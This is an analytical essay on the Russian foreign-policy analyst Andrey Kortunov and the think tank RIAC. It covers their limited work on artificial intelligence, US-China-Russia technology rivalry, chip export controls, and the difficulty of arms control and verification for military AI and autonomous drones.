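# Andrey Kortunov on artificial intelligence, great-power technology rivalry and arms control

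## Kortunov, RIAC and its research on artificial intelligence

Andrey Kortunov is a Russian historian and foreign-policy analyst who headed the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank, from 2011 to 2023. He writes mostly about relations among Russia, China and the United States, international institutions and arms races, and only a little about artificial intelligence (AI). RIAC has published research on AI since at least 2018, but almost all of it is by other people and does not necessarily reflect his views.

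Technology rivalry and arms control, two of his regular subjects, nevertheless bear on AI. Technology rivalry is competition between states for the lead in technologies that bring economic and military power, such as AI and advanced chips. Arms control consists of agreed limits on developing, holding or using weapons, usually with some means of checking compliance. Both overlap with AI governance, the rules, institutions and agreements by which states and companies try to direct how AI is developed and used.

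### Career

Kortunov trained as a specialist on the United States. He graduated from the Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO), the foreign ministry's university, in 1979 and finished his postgraduate studies at the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Institute for U.S. and Canada Studies in 1982, according to Peking University's *Andrey Kortunov* (2024). He holds a doctorate in history from the same institute, according to the note to the SMU Center for Presidential History's *Interview with Andrey Kortunov* (2021).

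He stayed at the institute until 1995 and rose to deputy director. The fullest account of these years is *Andrey Kortunov*, a profile by PIR Center, a Russian organisation that studies nuclear non-proliferation and has had him on its advisory board since 2003. The profile lists internships at the Soviet embassies in London and Washington and at the Soviet delegation to the United Nations, teaching posts abroad, including one at Berkeley, and the leadership of several public organisations in higher education and the social sciences. It describes the non-technical background of an Americanist who started work in the last decade of the Cold War.

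According to PIR Center, Kortunov was RIAC's director general from 2011 to 2023 and its academic director from 2023 to 2025, and is still a RIAC member. RIAC's *Annual Report 2023* also lists him as academic director, with Ivan Timofeev, previously a programme director under him, as director general. Kortunov therefore headed RIAC during all of its 2018 and 2019 AI projects, but had moved to the academic post by the end of 2023, the year RIAC began its later programme on technology policy.

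### RIAC and the Russian state

President Dmitry Medvedev established RIAC by a decree dated 2 February 2010. RIAC names five founders: the foreign ministry, the ministry of education and science, the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, and the news agency Interfax. In 2023 Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, chaired its board of trustees, and Igor Ivanov, foreign minister from 1998 to 2004, was its president. Its members included many academics, deputy ministers of foreign affairs and finance, the serving ambassadors to Washington, London and Beijing, and the head of Sberbank, the country's largest bank.

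The annual report lists income from a subsidy, membership dues, business activity and donations. Under Russian budget law a subsidy is public money, so the state very probably provides part of the funding, though the accounts do not identify any payer.

In *General Information*, RIAC describes itself as a non-profit "academic and diplomatic think tank" and a link between the state, scholars, business and civil society. In its annual report, however, RIAC gives priority to research support for government agencies, and Lavrov writes there that his ministry pays constant attention to the council's proposals. RIAC also sets itself, in the same sentence, the goals of analysing world politics without bias and raising foreign audiences' trust in Russia, which can easily conflict.

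In Daily Excelsior's *New chief of Russia’s premium think tank calls for positive balance*, the Press Trust of India called RIAC "Kremlin-backed" when it reported that Dmitry Trenin, a retired colonel with experience in nuclear and space arms talks, had become the council's president in April 2026. Despite its closeness to the state, RIAC has published unwelcome findings. One analysis in its AI project concluded that Russia could not hope for global leadership because it lagged in very large neural networks.

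While director general of RIAC, Kortunov addressed the Federation Council, the upper house of the Russian parliament, on the outlook for international relations. According to RIAC's summary, he set out scenarios for new political and economic crises, pointed to the struggle between the United States and China for technological leadership, and recommended a deeper strategic dialogue with Beijing. Technology was one of several topics he covered, along with wars in the Middle East and the troubles of the European Union.

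### The AI research of 2018 and 2019

The first event to link Kortunov with AI was a session, "Artificial Intelligence and Global Security", which RIAC helped to organise at OpenTalks.AI, a Moscow conference that RIAC described as the largest AI forum in Russia. The session took place between 7 and 9 February, almost certainly in 2018, since the conference posted a fellow speaker's slides on 1 March 2018 and the slides advertise a contest that had opened that January.

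Kortunov took part as director general, and Timofeev moderated. The other speakers came from business: Ulvi Kasimov, board chairman of IQ One; Esther Dyson, the American investor, then a director of the Russian search company Yandex; Eugeny Kuznetsov, who represented Singularity University in Russia; and Olga Afanasjeva, chief operating officer of the AI company GoodAI. The discussion covered how AI affects international relations and global security, and how to use it ethically to avoid a new arms race.

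Afanasjeva (2018), in *Solving the AI Race*, presented a contest with $15,000 in prizes for ideas on reducing the risks of a race towards "transformative AI". She named two risks: developers and other key players might skimp on safety or ignore agreements in order to use the technology sooner, and its benefits might go to a select few. These are standard worries about racing, and they apply to companies as much as to armies. Whether Kortunov shared them at the time is unknown. RIAC's notice lists the speakers and themes but doesn't report anyone's remarks, so his appearance is evidence of his interest in the subject but of little else.

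Later that year, RIAC published its main work on AI, *International and Social Consequences of Using Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2018), a 60-page collection in Russian by S.V. Karelov, M.V. Karlyuk, A.G. Kolonin, N.M. Markotkin and D.R. Sheftelovich. It is number 44 in RIAC's series of working papers. Ivanov was editor-in-chief, and Timofeev was among the editors who prepared it for print. Kortunov was neither an author nor an editor. The paper also carries a notice that the opinions in it are the authors' own and may differ from RIAC's, so his position as head of the council is no reason to attribute its arguments to him.

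The introduction argues that distrust between the great powers creates a real danger that they will race to build military AI. Treaties cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but the development of military AI remains in a "grey zone" of international law. "Weak" AI, which handles narrow tasks, is already used in everything from mobile phones to military equipment. "Strong" AI, able to take conscious management decisions independently, is on the agenda, and its arrival would call into question the global division of labour and the existing order of international security. The introduction adds that AI will play a growing part in strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more weapons.

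It then makes the stronger claim that the temptation to get ahead is too great for states to take humanitarian considerations seriously. If that is right, appeals to ethics will do very little, and any limits will have to rest on the interests of the states that accept them. But the introduction gives no argument for this claim, and the history of the chemical and biological treaties it mentions earlier is at least some evidence against it.

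Sheftelovich's opening chapter is more matter-of-fact. He attributes the progress of the preceding years to faster computers and large amounts of labelled data. A leading Intel processor performed 1.4 billion operations a second in 2001, and its 2011 successor about 120 billion, while a 2011 graphics card built for video games could perform 675 billion. He also notes that the line between weak and strong AI keeps moving. At the start of 2016, people thought the board game Go required strong AI, but after the program AlphaGo beat a champion that March, they considered it a problem for weak AI.

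Sheftelovich's chapter in the paper by Karelov and colleagues also includes some concrete observations about weapons. Short-range air and missile defences already fire without a human decision, because human operators react too slowly. Modern anti-ship missiles fired in a salvo can divide targets among themselves by importance. Sheftelovich considered the most promising next step for armed forces to be robotic platforms that recognise and track targets automatically, which would lead to them deciding autonomously to strike. Leading military powers were already researching this by the end of 2017, mainly for land, surface and underwater vehicles. On this account, the shift towards autonomous weapons that worries arms controllers had partly happened before negotiations on it began.

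The same chapter lists weaknesses that would matter in a weapon. A system that learns from labelled examples has trouble with an object that fits none of its categories. Small changes can also mislead it. A pair of harmless-looking glasses can defeat face recognition, and an alteration invisible to a human can make a program mistake a panda for a monkey. Other limits in the chapter are more dated. Sheftelovich thought that no algorithm for proving mathematical statements did much better than trying every chain of reasoning, but AI systems now prove hard theorems.

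The remaining chapters deal with AI as a blessing or threat to humanity, "AI nationalism and AI nationalisation", a world without work, and ethics and law. The one on nationalism is the longest, at about a third of the paper. The chapter on blessings and threats seems to have an English counterpart in RIAC's *Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the founder of the software project Aigents. The article reports on several conferences on human-level AI and related subjects that the Czech Technical University hosted in Prague in August 2018, with speakers from Microsoft, Facebook, MIT and the American military research agency DARPA. Russian and American researchers in the field still met routinely at that time.

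RIAC launched the working paper at a conference of the same name in Moscow on 6 November 2018. One session covered the technological race and Russian, Chinese and American strategies for AI, another covered AI in conventional weapons, lethal autonomous systems and cyber security, and a third covered ethics, law and jobs. RIAC names three opening speakers: Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a retired general and ambassador; Andrey Kolosovsky of Microsoft Russia, also a RIAC member; and the mathematician Andrei Sobolevski. Kortunov does not appear in RIAC's account of the conference.

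The next year brought three smaller events, which RIAC lists under its AI project:

- a workshop on 26 June 2019 at Bauman Moscow State Technical University, "Sociality and Digitalization: Boundaries of Autonomy"
- a seminar on 11 September in Beijing on new technologies and international relations, which the Huayu analytical centre organised
- a lecture on 29 October by Steve Crown, a vice-president of Microsoft, on AI and human rights, with RIAC as host

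The project also produced half a dozen analyses, an interview with Maxim Fedorov of the Moscow technical university Skoltech, and a few columns, including one on the malicious use of AI. RIAC's summary does not link Kortunov to any of this work. As far as the record shows, his part in the project was to run the institution that carried it out.

### The technology policy programme and Kortunov's essay

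In 2023 RIAC started a broader project on technology policy. RIAC's *International Dimensions of Technology Policy* describes its purpose as a critical look at the policies of states that matter strategically to Russia. It covers AI as one of several strategic technologies, along with quantum computing, supercomputers, microelectronics and cloud services, and also covers the regulation of global technology companies. The first year's working paper was on India, and shorter articles covered Japan, semiconductors and the threat from quantum computers. Anastasia Tolstukhina, one of the editors of the 2018 working paper, wrote an article on American technology policy under rivalry with China.

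Kortunov also contributed to the project, and here he wrote about AI directly. RIAC lists his essay "On the Way to Artificial Intelligence: The Coming of Laplace's Demon" among the project's key publications for the year. The essay originally appeared in the first 2023 issue of the publication *The Invisible Dimension*. Laplace's demon is an imaginary intellect that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814. It would know every force in nature and the position of every particle, and could therefore calculate the entire future.

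The passage RIAC quotes is about espionage. Kortunov writes that the romance of James Bond is over and that intelligence work is turning from a duel of human minds into a "no less fierce high-tech battle" that outsiders hardly see. Together with the title, this suggests that he was thinking of AI as a prediction tool for intelligence services. That is a military use of AI in the broad sense, though very different from autonomous weapons, and a single quoted sentence is weak support for any view about how states should limit the technology.

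RIAC's website has continued to publish AI research by others. Bordachev, a RIAC member and programme director of the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian foreign-policy forum, introduced a report on AI in world politics on the site. The report is by young Russian and Chinese authors who took part in a Valdai programme in 2024–2025.

### The newspaper columns

Most of Kortunov's regular commentary in English appears in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. His author page there, *Andrey Kortunov*, lists 48 columns from July 2020 to October 2024, nearly one a month from 2021 on. None mentions AI in its headline or summary. The closest are columns on space (February 2024), the arms race (April 2024) and ice-breakers (July 2024).

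The headlines and one-line summaries show only what each column is mainly about, and AI may well come up further down in some of them. The outlet also affects the choice of subjects. Nineteen of the 48 headlines name the United States, Washington or President Biden, most of them critically, and many others concern Russia's ties with China or organisations in which the two work together. Editors at a Chinese state newspaper have good reason to want a Russian contributor to write about these subjects.

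Many of Kortunov's columns also follow the diplomatic calendar of BRICS summits, UN meetings and state visits, but he still had opportunities to write about AI. The first international AI Safety Summit began in Britain on 1 November 2023, with China among the participants. His column that day was about the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, and about moving from a balance of power to a balance of interests.

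## Technology rivalry among the United States, China and Russia

In the columns where Kortunov sets out his view of the three powers, he never explains how AI changes their relative strength. He comes closest in CGTN's *Can U.S. new tariffs trigger structural changes in global economy?* (2025), written in April just after President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. Kortunov warned that protectionism would leave the major powers less willing and less able to deal together with common risks "from climate change to artificial intelligence governance". In that passage he treats AI as a problem that states share rather than something they compete over.

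Others in Moscow treat technological leadership as a prize. Vladimir Putin told students in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will rule the world" (Nocetti 2020). Tolstukhina, who heads RIAC's programme on technology policy, expects the leader of the current technological revolution to have great influence over world politics and the economy. Kortunov writes about technology mostly as a link between economies that is expensive to cut. One can still test his general argument on AI, because chips, computing power, money and skilled people can all be counted, but he does not apply it to AI himself.

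### Whether Russia gains from the confrontation

Many Russians believe that a long quarrel between Washington and Beijing benefits Russia by making it more valuable to China. In *Does China-US confrontation meet Russia’s interests?* (Global Times, 2020), Kortunov granted that this "might be true to some extent" but thought the risks were larger. A global recession would badly damage Russia's fragile economy, and a large war could drag Russia in. Moscow could not mediate either, because its own relations with Washington were hardly better than Beijing's.

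He weighed the 2025 tariffs in the same way. Sanctions had already reduced Russia's trade with the United States to almost nothing, and the split between Washington and its allies served Moscow's immediate political interests. But a world slump would reduce Russian growth by cutting demand for the country's commodities.

In 2020, Kortunov based his hope on the interdependence of the United States and China. The United States would be the first to suffer if China stopped driving the world economy, and China would lose its most lucrative market if the United States imploded. He thought this interdependence should eventually outweigh ideology and electoral calculation, but only after a generational change in American politics, which he did not expect before 2024.

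In June 2024 Kortunov applied the same reasoning to tariffs. President Biden had kept most of Trump's duties on more than $300 billion of Chinese goods, yet the American trade deficit widened to $74.6 billion that April. In May Biden raised duties on $18 billion of imports, including computer chips and batteries for electric vehicles. Kortunov argued that American companies leaving China would mostly move to third countries, because the real problems were decaying infrastructure, poor vocational training and political uncertainty in the United States. He recommended a long-term plan of re-industrialisation in the spirit of Roosevelt's New Deal. One month's deficit is weak evidence for his argument, but he correctly predicted that protectionism would increase whoever won the November election.

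The chip trade is hard to reconcile with the argument from interdependence. In her 2023 report on American technology policy, Tolstukhina observes that the technological war began when the American and Chinese economies were at their most interdependent. She says it began because China had turned from a manageable junior partner into a rival, and because Washington feared that Chinese technology would strengthen the country's armed forces. Nvidia, the American maker of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, held 88 percent of the world market in late 2022 and, by one estimate, almost 95 percent of the Chinese market. The stronger side can use such uneven interdependence as a weapon, and Tolstukhina herself notes that the world's reliance on American components, software and intellectual property gives the United States leverage through sanctions.

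Kortunov's column on tariffs doesn't deal with export controls, which stop a country's firms from selling certain products abroad. A tariff on Chinese chips makes them more expensive for American buyers, and he may well be right that it brings the United States no prosperity. Export controls serve a different purpose. A government may accept losses for its own companies if it expects its rival to lose more, so the claim that trade is not a zero-sum game doesn't settle whether the controls work.

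A defender of Kortunov could answer that the controls push China to make its own chips. Olga Ponomareva writes in the Gaidar Institute's *The Technological Rivalry Between the U.S. and China Is Exacerbating Global Fragmentation* that restrictions on Huawei and ZTE sped up China's replacement of imports. A contributor to *Russia — USA — China*, a RIAC project on high-tech competition, likewise warns that Washington may lose its influence over China and gain a powerful competitor.

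Tolstukhina's figures partly support this reply. SMIC, China's largest chip maker, began mass production of 28-nanometre chips in 2016 and reportedly started making much more advanced 7-nanometre chips in 2021. But those chips cost about ten times as much as the equivalent from Taiwan's TSMC. China met 16 percent of its own demand for chips in 2020, against a target of 40 percent, and one consultancy expected it to reach at most 33 percent by 2030. The controls have therefore been costly but have not stopped China. Kortunov was right about the cost, but it has not yet made politicians relent. He seems to have half expected this, since he wrote around the time of Biden's election that a trade agreement might prevent a full trade war but would not end "technological competition".

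Kortunov's conclusion about Russia is more convincing than his hope for the great powers. If China is short of advanced chips, it has few to spare for Russia, so Russia has good reason not to welcome the confrontation between China and the United States, at least on AI.

### Whether Russia is an independent pole

In November 2020, Kortunov wrote, "Let's face it - no US-China-Russia triangle exists now". The image of a triangle comes from the early 1970s, when Henry Kissinger used the split between Moscow and Beijing to American advantage. Kortunov considered two ways Biden might try to repeat this.

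Kortunov expected the United States to pursue "dual containment", putting pressure on China and Russia at once and treating China as a peer and Russia as a rogue state. Washington could instead court Russia, the weaker adversary, against China, but Trump had tried this and failed, and Kortunov thought the United States had nothing to offer Putin that would make him reconsider his friendship with Xi Jinping. Washington could also come to terms with China and put pressure on Russia. This would be much cheaper, because a full confrontation with China would mean less trade, higher military spending and broken "global technological chains", while the American and Russian economies hardly depended on each other. But Beijing would want the United States to give up its claim to global hegemony, and would not help to corner Russia in any case. Kortunov thought dual containment would lead to a new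 bipolar world, and that if a triangle of powers did appear, China would be at the top of it.

Kortunov describes Russia as weaker than the United States and China but partly protected by its partnership with China, rather than as an equal third pole. This description fits Russia's position in AI very well.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* calls the AI world "currently bipolar". The United States had forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15 percent, leaving about a tenth for everyone else, including Russia. American companies invested $149 billion in AI between 2013 and 2021, according to Tolstukhina, who calls China the "main and sole rival" of the United States. She thought China had a chance of taking the lead in AI research within years.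 In January 2026 American technology still dominated at the frontier, but Chinese companies had found a worldwide market for cheaper models, according to DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026).

Not everyone at RIAC accepts the word "bipolar". Tolstukhina's interview with Vassily Kashin, a specialist at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, opens with the caution that it may be a little early to speak of a bipolar era in technology. But the same sentence describes the United States and China as the "two undisputed tech leaders" and raises the question of what Russia should do between them. The disagreement is about how firmly the world has divided, and neither side proposes Russia as a third leader.

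Russian and foreign analysts have been pessimistic for years about Russia's place in the technology rivalry. The Carnegie Endowment's *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) gave Russia "no chance" of catching up with the United States and China even if it made AI its highest priority, though it might lead locally in certain areas. The RIAC analysis that ruled out global leadership for Russia pointed to the same lag. An article in the online journal Riddle described Russia's technological platform as arguably the smallest of the three and more vulnerable than the American and Chinese blocs, partly because the country is poor at turning military inventions into commercial products.

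In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, a July commentary for Carnegie Politika, the economist Kiselev (2026) blames the war in Ukraine, Western sanctions and the emigration of huge numbers of specialists for widening Russia's technological gap. Research and development spending has barely changed as a share of Russian GDP since 2010. Shares in VK, which runs Russia's main social network, have lost more than 80 percent of their value in five years despite state support. GigaChat, a Russian AI model, is a niche product mainly for the domestic market, especially the state.

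Kiselev's article gives the example of Nebius, a Dutch-based company set up by the founder of Yandex, which signed a contract worth billions of dollars in 2025 to supply Microsoft with computing power for AI. Kiselev argues that no firm in Russia could have won the contract, because of sanctions and because no global corporation wants Russian agencies to have access to its data. Russia produces people who can build AI businesses but then loses them. The United States benefits from this kind of migration; by Tolstukhina's figures, about 77 percent of foreign students who finished their studies at American universities between 2000 and 2015 stayed to work.

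Kiselev's comparison of stock market value with GDP (45 percent in Russia, 80 percent in China and 195 percent in the United States) is weaker evidence, because the figures are from 2020 and cover every industry. He also claims that countries where a small circle has all the power are destined for technological stagnation, but China, the world's second AI power, is a counterexample. Weak property rights and the flight of skilled people are enough to explain Russia's position.

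The Russian government's stated aims are now more defensive than Putin's remark of 2017. At a conference of the state-owned bank Sber on 26 November 2026, Putin still wanted Russia at the forefront of AI, but he also said that having the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority. According to *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he proposed updating the national AI strategy, which runs to 2036. He called for AI throughout the economy, data centres, modernised power grids, and large and small nuclear plants to supply them. He also said Russia should set its own requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models, the large general models on which other applications are built. He acknowledged that such models keep getting more expensive and need huge new investments,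 and he doubted that they would pay off for the banks that lend money for them.

Sputnik reports no budget or number of chips for any of this. Putin's main evidence of Russian strength was that the country's researchers are among the most cited in the field. That may be true, but Russia has long struggled to put its research to use. Kiselev recalls that in 2016 Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science at MIT, told a Russian audience that they wanted "the milk without the cow".

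The best argument for counting Russia as an independent power, despite these figures, is that AI is only one part of power. A country with nuclear weapons and large energy exports can follow its own foreign policy without a leading AI company. It may also manage with models somewhat behind the best if it can make or buy them, though a country under Western sanctions would largely have to buy them from China.

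### Whether partnership with China means dependence

In August 2024 Kortunov rejected the common Western description of Russia as China's "junior partner" and dismissed each of the usual signs of dependence. He argued that trade volume proves little, since China is the main trading partner of around 140 countries. Russia sells China mostly oil and gas, but it is adding other exports, such as farm products. It also sells advanced weapons to India and holds military exercises with countries as different as Iran and Laos.

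The only test Kortunov accepted was whether China had both the capacity and the political will to limit Russia's freedom of action by making the Kremlin adjust its foreign policy to "friendly advice" from Beijing. He asked whether anyone had seen specific signs of this, and clearly thought no one had. He added that the alternative Western critics offered was for Russia to become a junior partner of the United States, which could not manage even its closest allies.

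This test is too narrow for technology, because a supplier seldom has to give advice to have influence. If Russian data centres ran on Chinese chips and Chinese models, Moscow would have a reason to avoid offending Beijing before Beijing said anything, and an outside observer would see only two governments that agreed. Putin seems to worry about this kind of power. He said in November 2026 that Russia must not end up in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. He also warned that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of users without their noticing. He named no country and probably had the West in mind, but both warnings apply equally to Chinese systems.

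Kortunov's other writing contains much of the evidence that the relationship between Russia and China is unequal. In January 2024 he noted that commodities made up 70 percent of Russia's exports to China and that direct investment was a very small part of the relationship. He wanted the two countries to move from "cooperation", in which each helps the other pursue its own goals, to "collaboration" on shared goals, including joint production chains. Babaev, Kortunov and colleagues (2023), in *Russian–Chinese Dialogue*, an annual RIAC report with Russian and Chinese authors, described Chinese goods moving into the markets that Western companies had left. Chinese cars had taken about a third of the Russian market, and computer equipment was among the bestsellers. They also wrote that in spring 2022 many analysts saw Chinese businesses hesitating to sign long-term contracts with Russia for fear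 of secondary sanctions, which are penalties on outsiders who deal with a sanctioned country. Chinese technology companies that still need American chips have particular reason to be careful.

In May 2026, Kortunov (2026) admitted in *Sino-Russian ties a boon for the world* that China's cooperation with Russia still lagged well behind its cooperation with the European Union and the United States in trade, investment and industry. Many more Chinese students and scholars were at Western universities than at Russian ones. He used this to argue that there is no anti-Western axis, and it does support that argument, but it also means that Russia matters much less to China than China does to Russia.

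Cooperation on AI has so far consisted largely of instructions and declarations. Chen's *Russian leader Putin tells government and top bank to work with China* reports that at the end of 2024 Putin ordered his government and Sber, formerly Sberbank, to cooperate further with China in AI research and development and to report on progress by April. In May 2025 he and Xi signed a joint statement that backed a central role for the United Nations in AI governance and opposed both the use of AI to maintain hegemony and the disruption of AI supply chains. Xinhua's *China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance* (2025) reports that Russia welcomed a Chinese action plan and was willing to work through bodies such as the China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center. China supplied most of the initiatives and Russia endorsed them. Xinhua mentions no joint model, shared computing power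 or funding.

Kortunov's denial that Beijing dictates Russian policy is fairly well supported. The strongest evidence for it is that China has invested so little in Russia that it owns little there to use as leverage. The Kremlin can also still try to build its own models, and Russia has something to trade. Wishnick, in *Russia and China’s Grand Strategy*, writes that the war in Ukraine has made China an indispensable partner for Russia but has also raised Russia's value to China, especially through its army's experience of fighting with drones. In the same column, though, Kortunov goes further and calls the whole idea of senior and junior partners "outdated and even archaic". That is much harder to believe in AI, where China has about 15 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance and Russia shares roughly a tenth with every remaining country except the United States.

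## Arms control, military AI and international rules

Kortunov's most direct statement on military AI is in *Is There Life After Arms Control Death?*, a June 2019 paper for the Valdai Discussion Club. He wrote that Russia and the United States had probably reached the limits of a race in numbers of nuclear weapons, but that "the technological race has just begun". He thought there was still time to "promptly shut down its most dangerous areas". His examples were AI, the militarisation of space and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action.

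He expected this to require very different forms of arms control. Informal norms and codes of conduct might "mean more than formalized agreements", and companies and civil society would matter as much as states. He didn't say which uses of AI were the most dangerous or how a code of conduct could stop any of them. A code may make a government hesitate, but a government that badly wants a weapon can ignore it with few consequences, so his means look much weaker than his aim requires.

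The rest of the paper, on nuclear weapons, suggests why he settled for informal measures. Washington had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles was collapsing, and he feared for New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear forces. A multilateral replacement would probably take decades. He therefore ranked preventing war above disarmament and recommended steps that he believed could improve strategic stability without a treaty, such as contacts between militaries, parallel cuts in the readiness of nuclear forces, and exchanges of information about doctrines and plans.

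Russian specialists have linked AI to strategic stability more explicitly. Karasev (2020), of the Moscow research institute IMEMO, reports that many experts want to take account of AI when assessing strategic stability, and he also raises the digitalisation of nuclear command and communications. Stefanovich (2025), of the same institute, argues that the collapse of arms control has made technology crucial to strategic stability. The basic worries are that a government has more reason to fire its missiles early if it thinks an enemy's software can find their hidden launchers, and that a warning system that misreads its data could start a war by accident.

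The informal steps Kortunov described suit this problem fairly well. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not legally binding and did not provide for inspections, which makes it the kind of norm he had described, though this comparison is an inference, not one he made himself.

Kortunov has written little about AI and weapons since 2019, and he does not seem to have published anything on ChatGPT or other generative AI. His later columns on arms races and institutions mention AI briefly or not at all, so applying their arguments to AI is an inference.

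### What might slow an arms race

In *US-led arms race could push mankind into the abyss* (2024), Kortunov cited Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures showing that world military spending reached $2.44 trillion in 2023, or 2.3 percent of the world's output, and that NATO countries accounted for 55 percent of it. He argued that an arms race causes mistrust and conflict as well as resulting from them. In his view, the more weapons stand ready for use, the greater the risk of accidental war, and governments come to care more about defeating an opponent than solving a problem.

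He did not expect the race to stop even if the current wars did, because military programmes have their own momentum. Missiles and submarines now in design will enter service in 15 to 20 years. He recalled President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the power of the military-industrial complex. He concluded from the Cold War that only "strong public pressure" could make reluctant leaders change course.

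The column is one-sided about who is to blame. Kortunov lists the treaties that the United States left or never ratified, but he doesn't mention that Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test-ban treaty that November. His remedy, public pressure, works best where people can organise against their government's military policy, which is far harder in Russia than in the United States. A government that faces no such pressure may wait for its rivals to restrain themselves.

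The claim that arms races feed mistrust probably applies even more strongly to AI. A general can count an enemy's tanks but can only guess how good its targeting software is, and armies tend to assume the worst when they are unsure. The point about momentum applies less well to AI. An army can put new software into existing drones within weeks, which leaves less time to negotiate before a weapon is in use, but it can remove the software just as quickly if governments agree on a limit.

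Kortunov was more ambitious about space. In *Space development: Star Wars or Star Trek?* (2024), he noted that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones, and that blinding a few satellites could do as much damage as a direct attack. He recommended negotiations based on a draft treaty that Russia and China had submitted in 2008. According to Kortunov, Moscow and Beijing wanted a comprehensive, legally binding and verifiable treaty. The 2008 draft, however, left verification to a possible later protocol.

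In the same column he criticised the American moratorium of April 2022 on destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. He accepted that it might reduce debris, but objected that it did not cover research, deployment or other kinds of test, "such as computer simulation". This is hard to reconcile with his preference in 2019 for informal norms, since the moratorium was one. Outsiders also could not check whether a laboratory was running simulations, so a space agreement that covered them would face the main difficulty of controlling AI, which is verification.

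His most general answer is to replace the balance of power with a balance of interests, an order based on accommodating what states want instead of matching their strength. He set this out in a November 2023 column after the Xiangshan Forum, where he heard some 1,800 security experts talk more about interests than about capabilities. He mentions the likely role of AI in future warfare only as one of the technical topics he had expected to dominate the forum.

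Kortunov anticipated the objection that power is solid and measurable while interests are fickle, and answered that states often misjudge power too. He argued that many wars began because one side thought the balance had shifted in its favour and expected the other to yield. A state that relies on the balance of power will also keep trying to improve its position, which leads to a race. One can infer that AI strengthens this argument, because the military value of a new model is very hard to estimate before a war.

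Kortunov admitted that the concept still needed working out. He asked how to tell legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, how to separate a nation's interests from those of powerful groups that speak in its name, and how far leaders should go to accommodate opponents. He did not answer these questions, which are the difficult part of any agreement. A government that believes autonomous drones will save its soldiers' lives has an interest in keeping them, and so far the theory gives no reason to rank that interest below a neighbour's interest in banning them. His own example of success is Russia and China, which are partners and can therefore manage differing interests much more easily than adversaries can. In July 2025 he told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the two countries kept their relations stable even though their interests "don't completely align".

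### Which institutions could make the rules

Kortunov has considered several forums where states might make such rules, and tends to prefer small groups with a specific task. In one sentence of a May 2024 column, he proposed that Russia, India and China hold consultations on strategic stability, partly as a way to build trust between Beijing and New Delhi. He thought that BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation had grown too large for the most sensitive subjects, and that any discussion of nuclear stability would have to include Pakistan.

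Such a group could discuss keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, although he does not suggest it. It could hardly limit military AI in general without the United States. When Hao reviewed the prospects of the wider three-way dialogue in *Don't count Russia-India-China triangle out just yet* in 2026, it had not formally restarted, though all three governments had left the possibility open.

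The United Nations has the opposite problem, since it includes nearly every state and they agree on little. Kortunov mentions AI only once in his September 2024 column on the UN's Summit of the Future, in a list of the goals of the summit's main document, the Pact for the Future. He does not discuss the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact in which governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly created both in August 2025.

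Kortunov called the Pact's goals commendable but vague and asked who "in his or her right mind" would object to them. His own government had just declined to support it. Africanews' *Russia declines to support UN's Pact for the Future* (2024) quotes Sergey Vershinin, a deputy foreign minister, as telling the summit that provisions adopted without consensus imposed no obligations on Russia. Kortunov's column, published two days later, doesn't mention this. In a 2025 statement with China, Russia backed a central role for the UN in AI governance, but its insistence on consensus would let it reject any particular rule the UN produced.

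Kortunov concluded from the summit that disagreements among states often come from real conflicts of interest that dialogue cannot remove. He sensibly recommended seeking "attainable compromises on specific matters" rather than general consensus. On AI, that would favour a narrow rule about, for example, nuclear launch decisions over a declaration on responsible technology.

A month later he suggested in a column that BRICS turn from a club for communication into a "global lab" that produces guidelines and models of cooperation for other bodies to adapt. He wanted BRICS to propose rules that reflect the interests of developing countries, because a small group of Western-led institutions had almost monopolised that work. The column does not mention AI. BRICS could plausibly draft principles for civilian AI, and China already has a centre for AI cooperation with the group. Agreeing on principles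 for weapons would be harder, because the members include rivals such as China and India, and Kortunov warned that enlargement would complicate the group's decisions.

### From missile launchers to software

An institution's ability to enforce limits on military AI depends heavily on what inspectors can see. New START allowed Russia and the United States each to deploy a combined total of 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Both sides declared where these were, satellites could photograph the silos, and inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. A government that built fifty extra missiles would have had to hide fifty large objects for years.

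A treaty might allow drones to recognise targets but require a human to approve every strike. Two drones from the same factory could have the same camera, processor and warhead, but one would mark a target and wait for an operator, while the other would attack as soon as its confidence in the target passed 90 percent. An inspector would have to read the software to tell them apart, and the owner would probably refuse because an enemy could learn from it how to fool the drone.

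Suppose the owner agrees anyway, and inspectors check 500 of the army's 10,000 drones at random and find no violation. If these were missile launchers, the result would be reassuring for months, since new ones take a long time to build. But the result for drones holds only until the next software update, which could change all 10,000 overnight.

One reply is to check how armies use their weapons instead of the weapons' code. Armies could keep tamper-proof records of who approved each strike and open them to investigators after a disputed attack. These records would help establish responsibility, but they could not prove beforehand that a drone was unable to act alone. Armies also want autonomy largely because jamming cuts the link between drone and operator, and a rule that depends on that link would be hardest to follow when it is jammed. Governments could limit things that are easier to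 observe, such as the kinds of target, the area of an attack or how long a weapon may operate, although some of these limits are also set in software.

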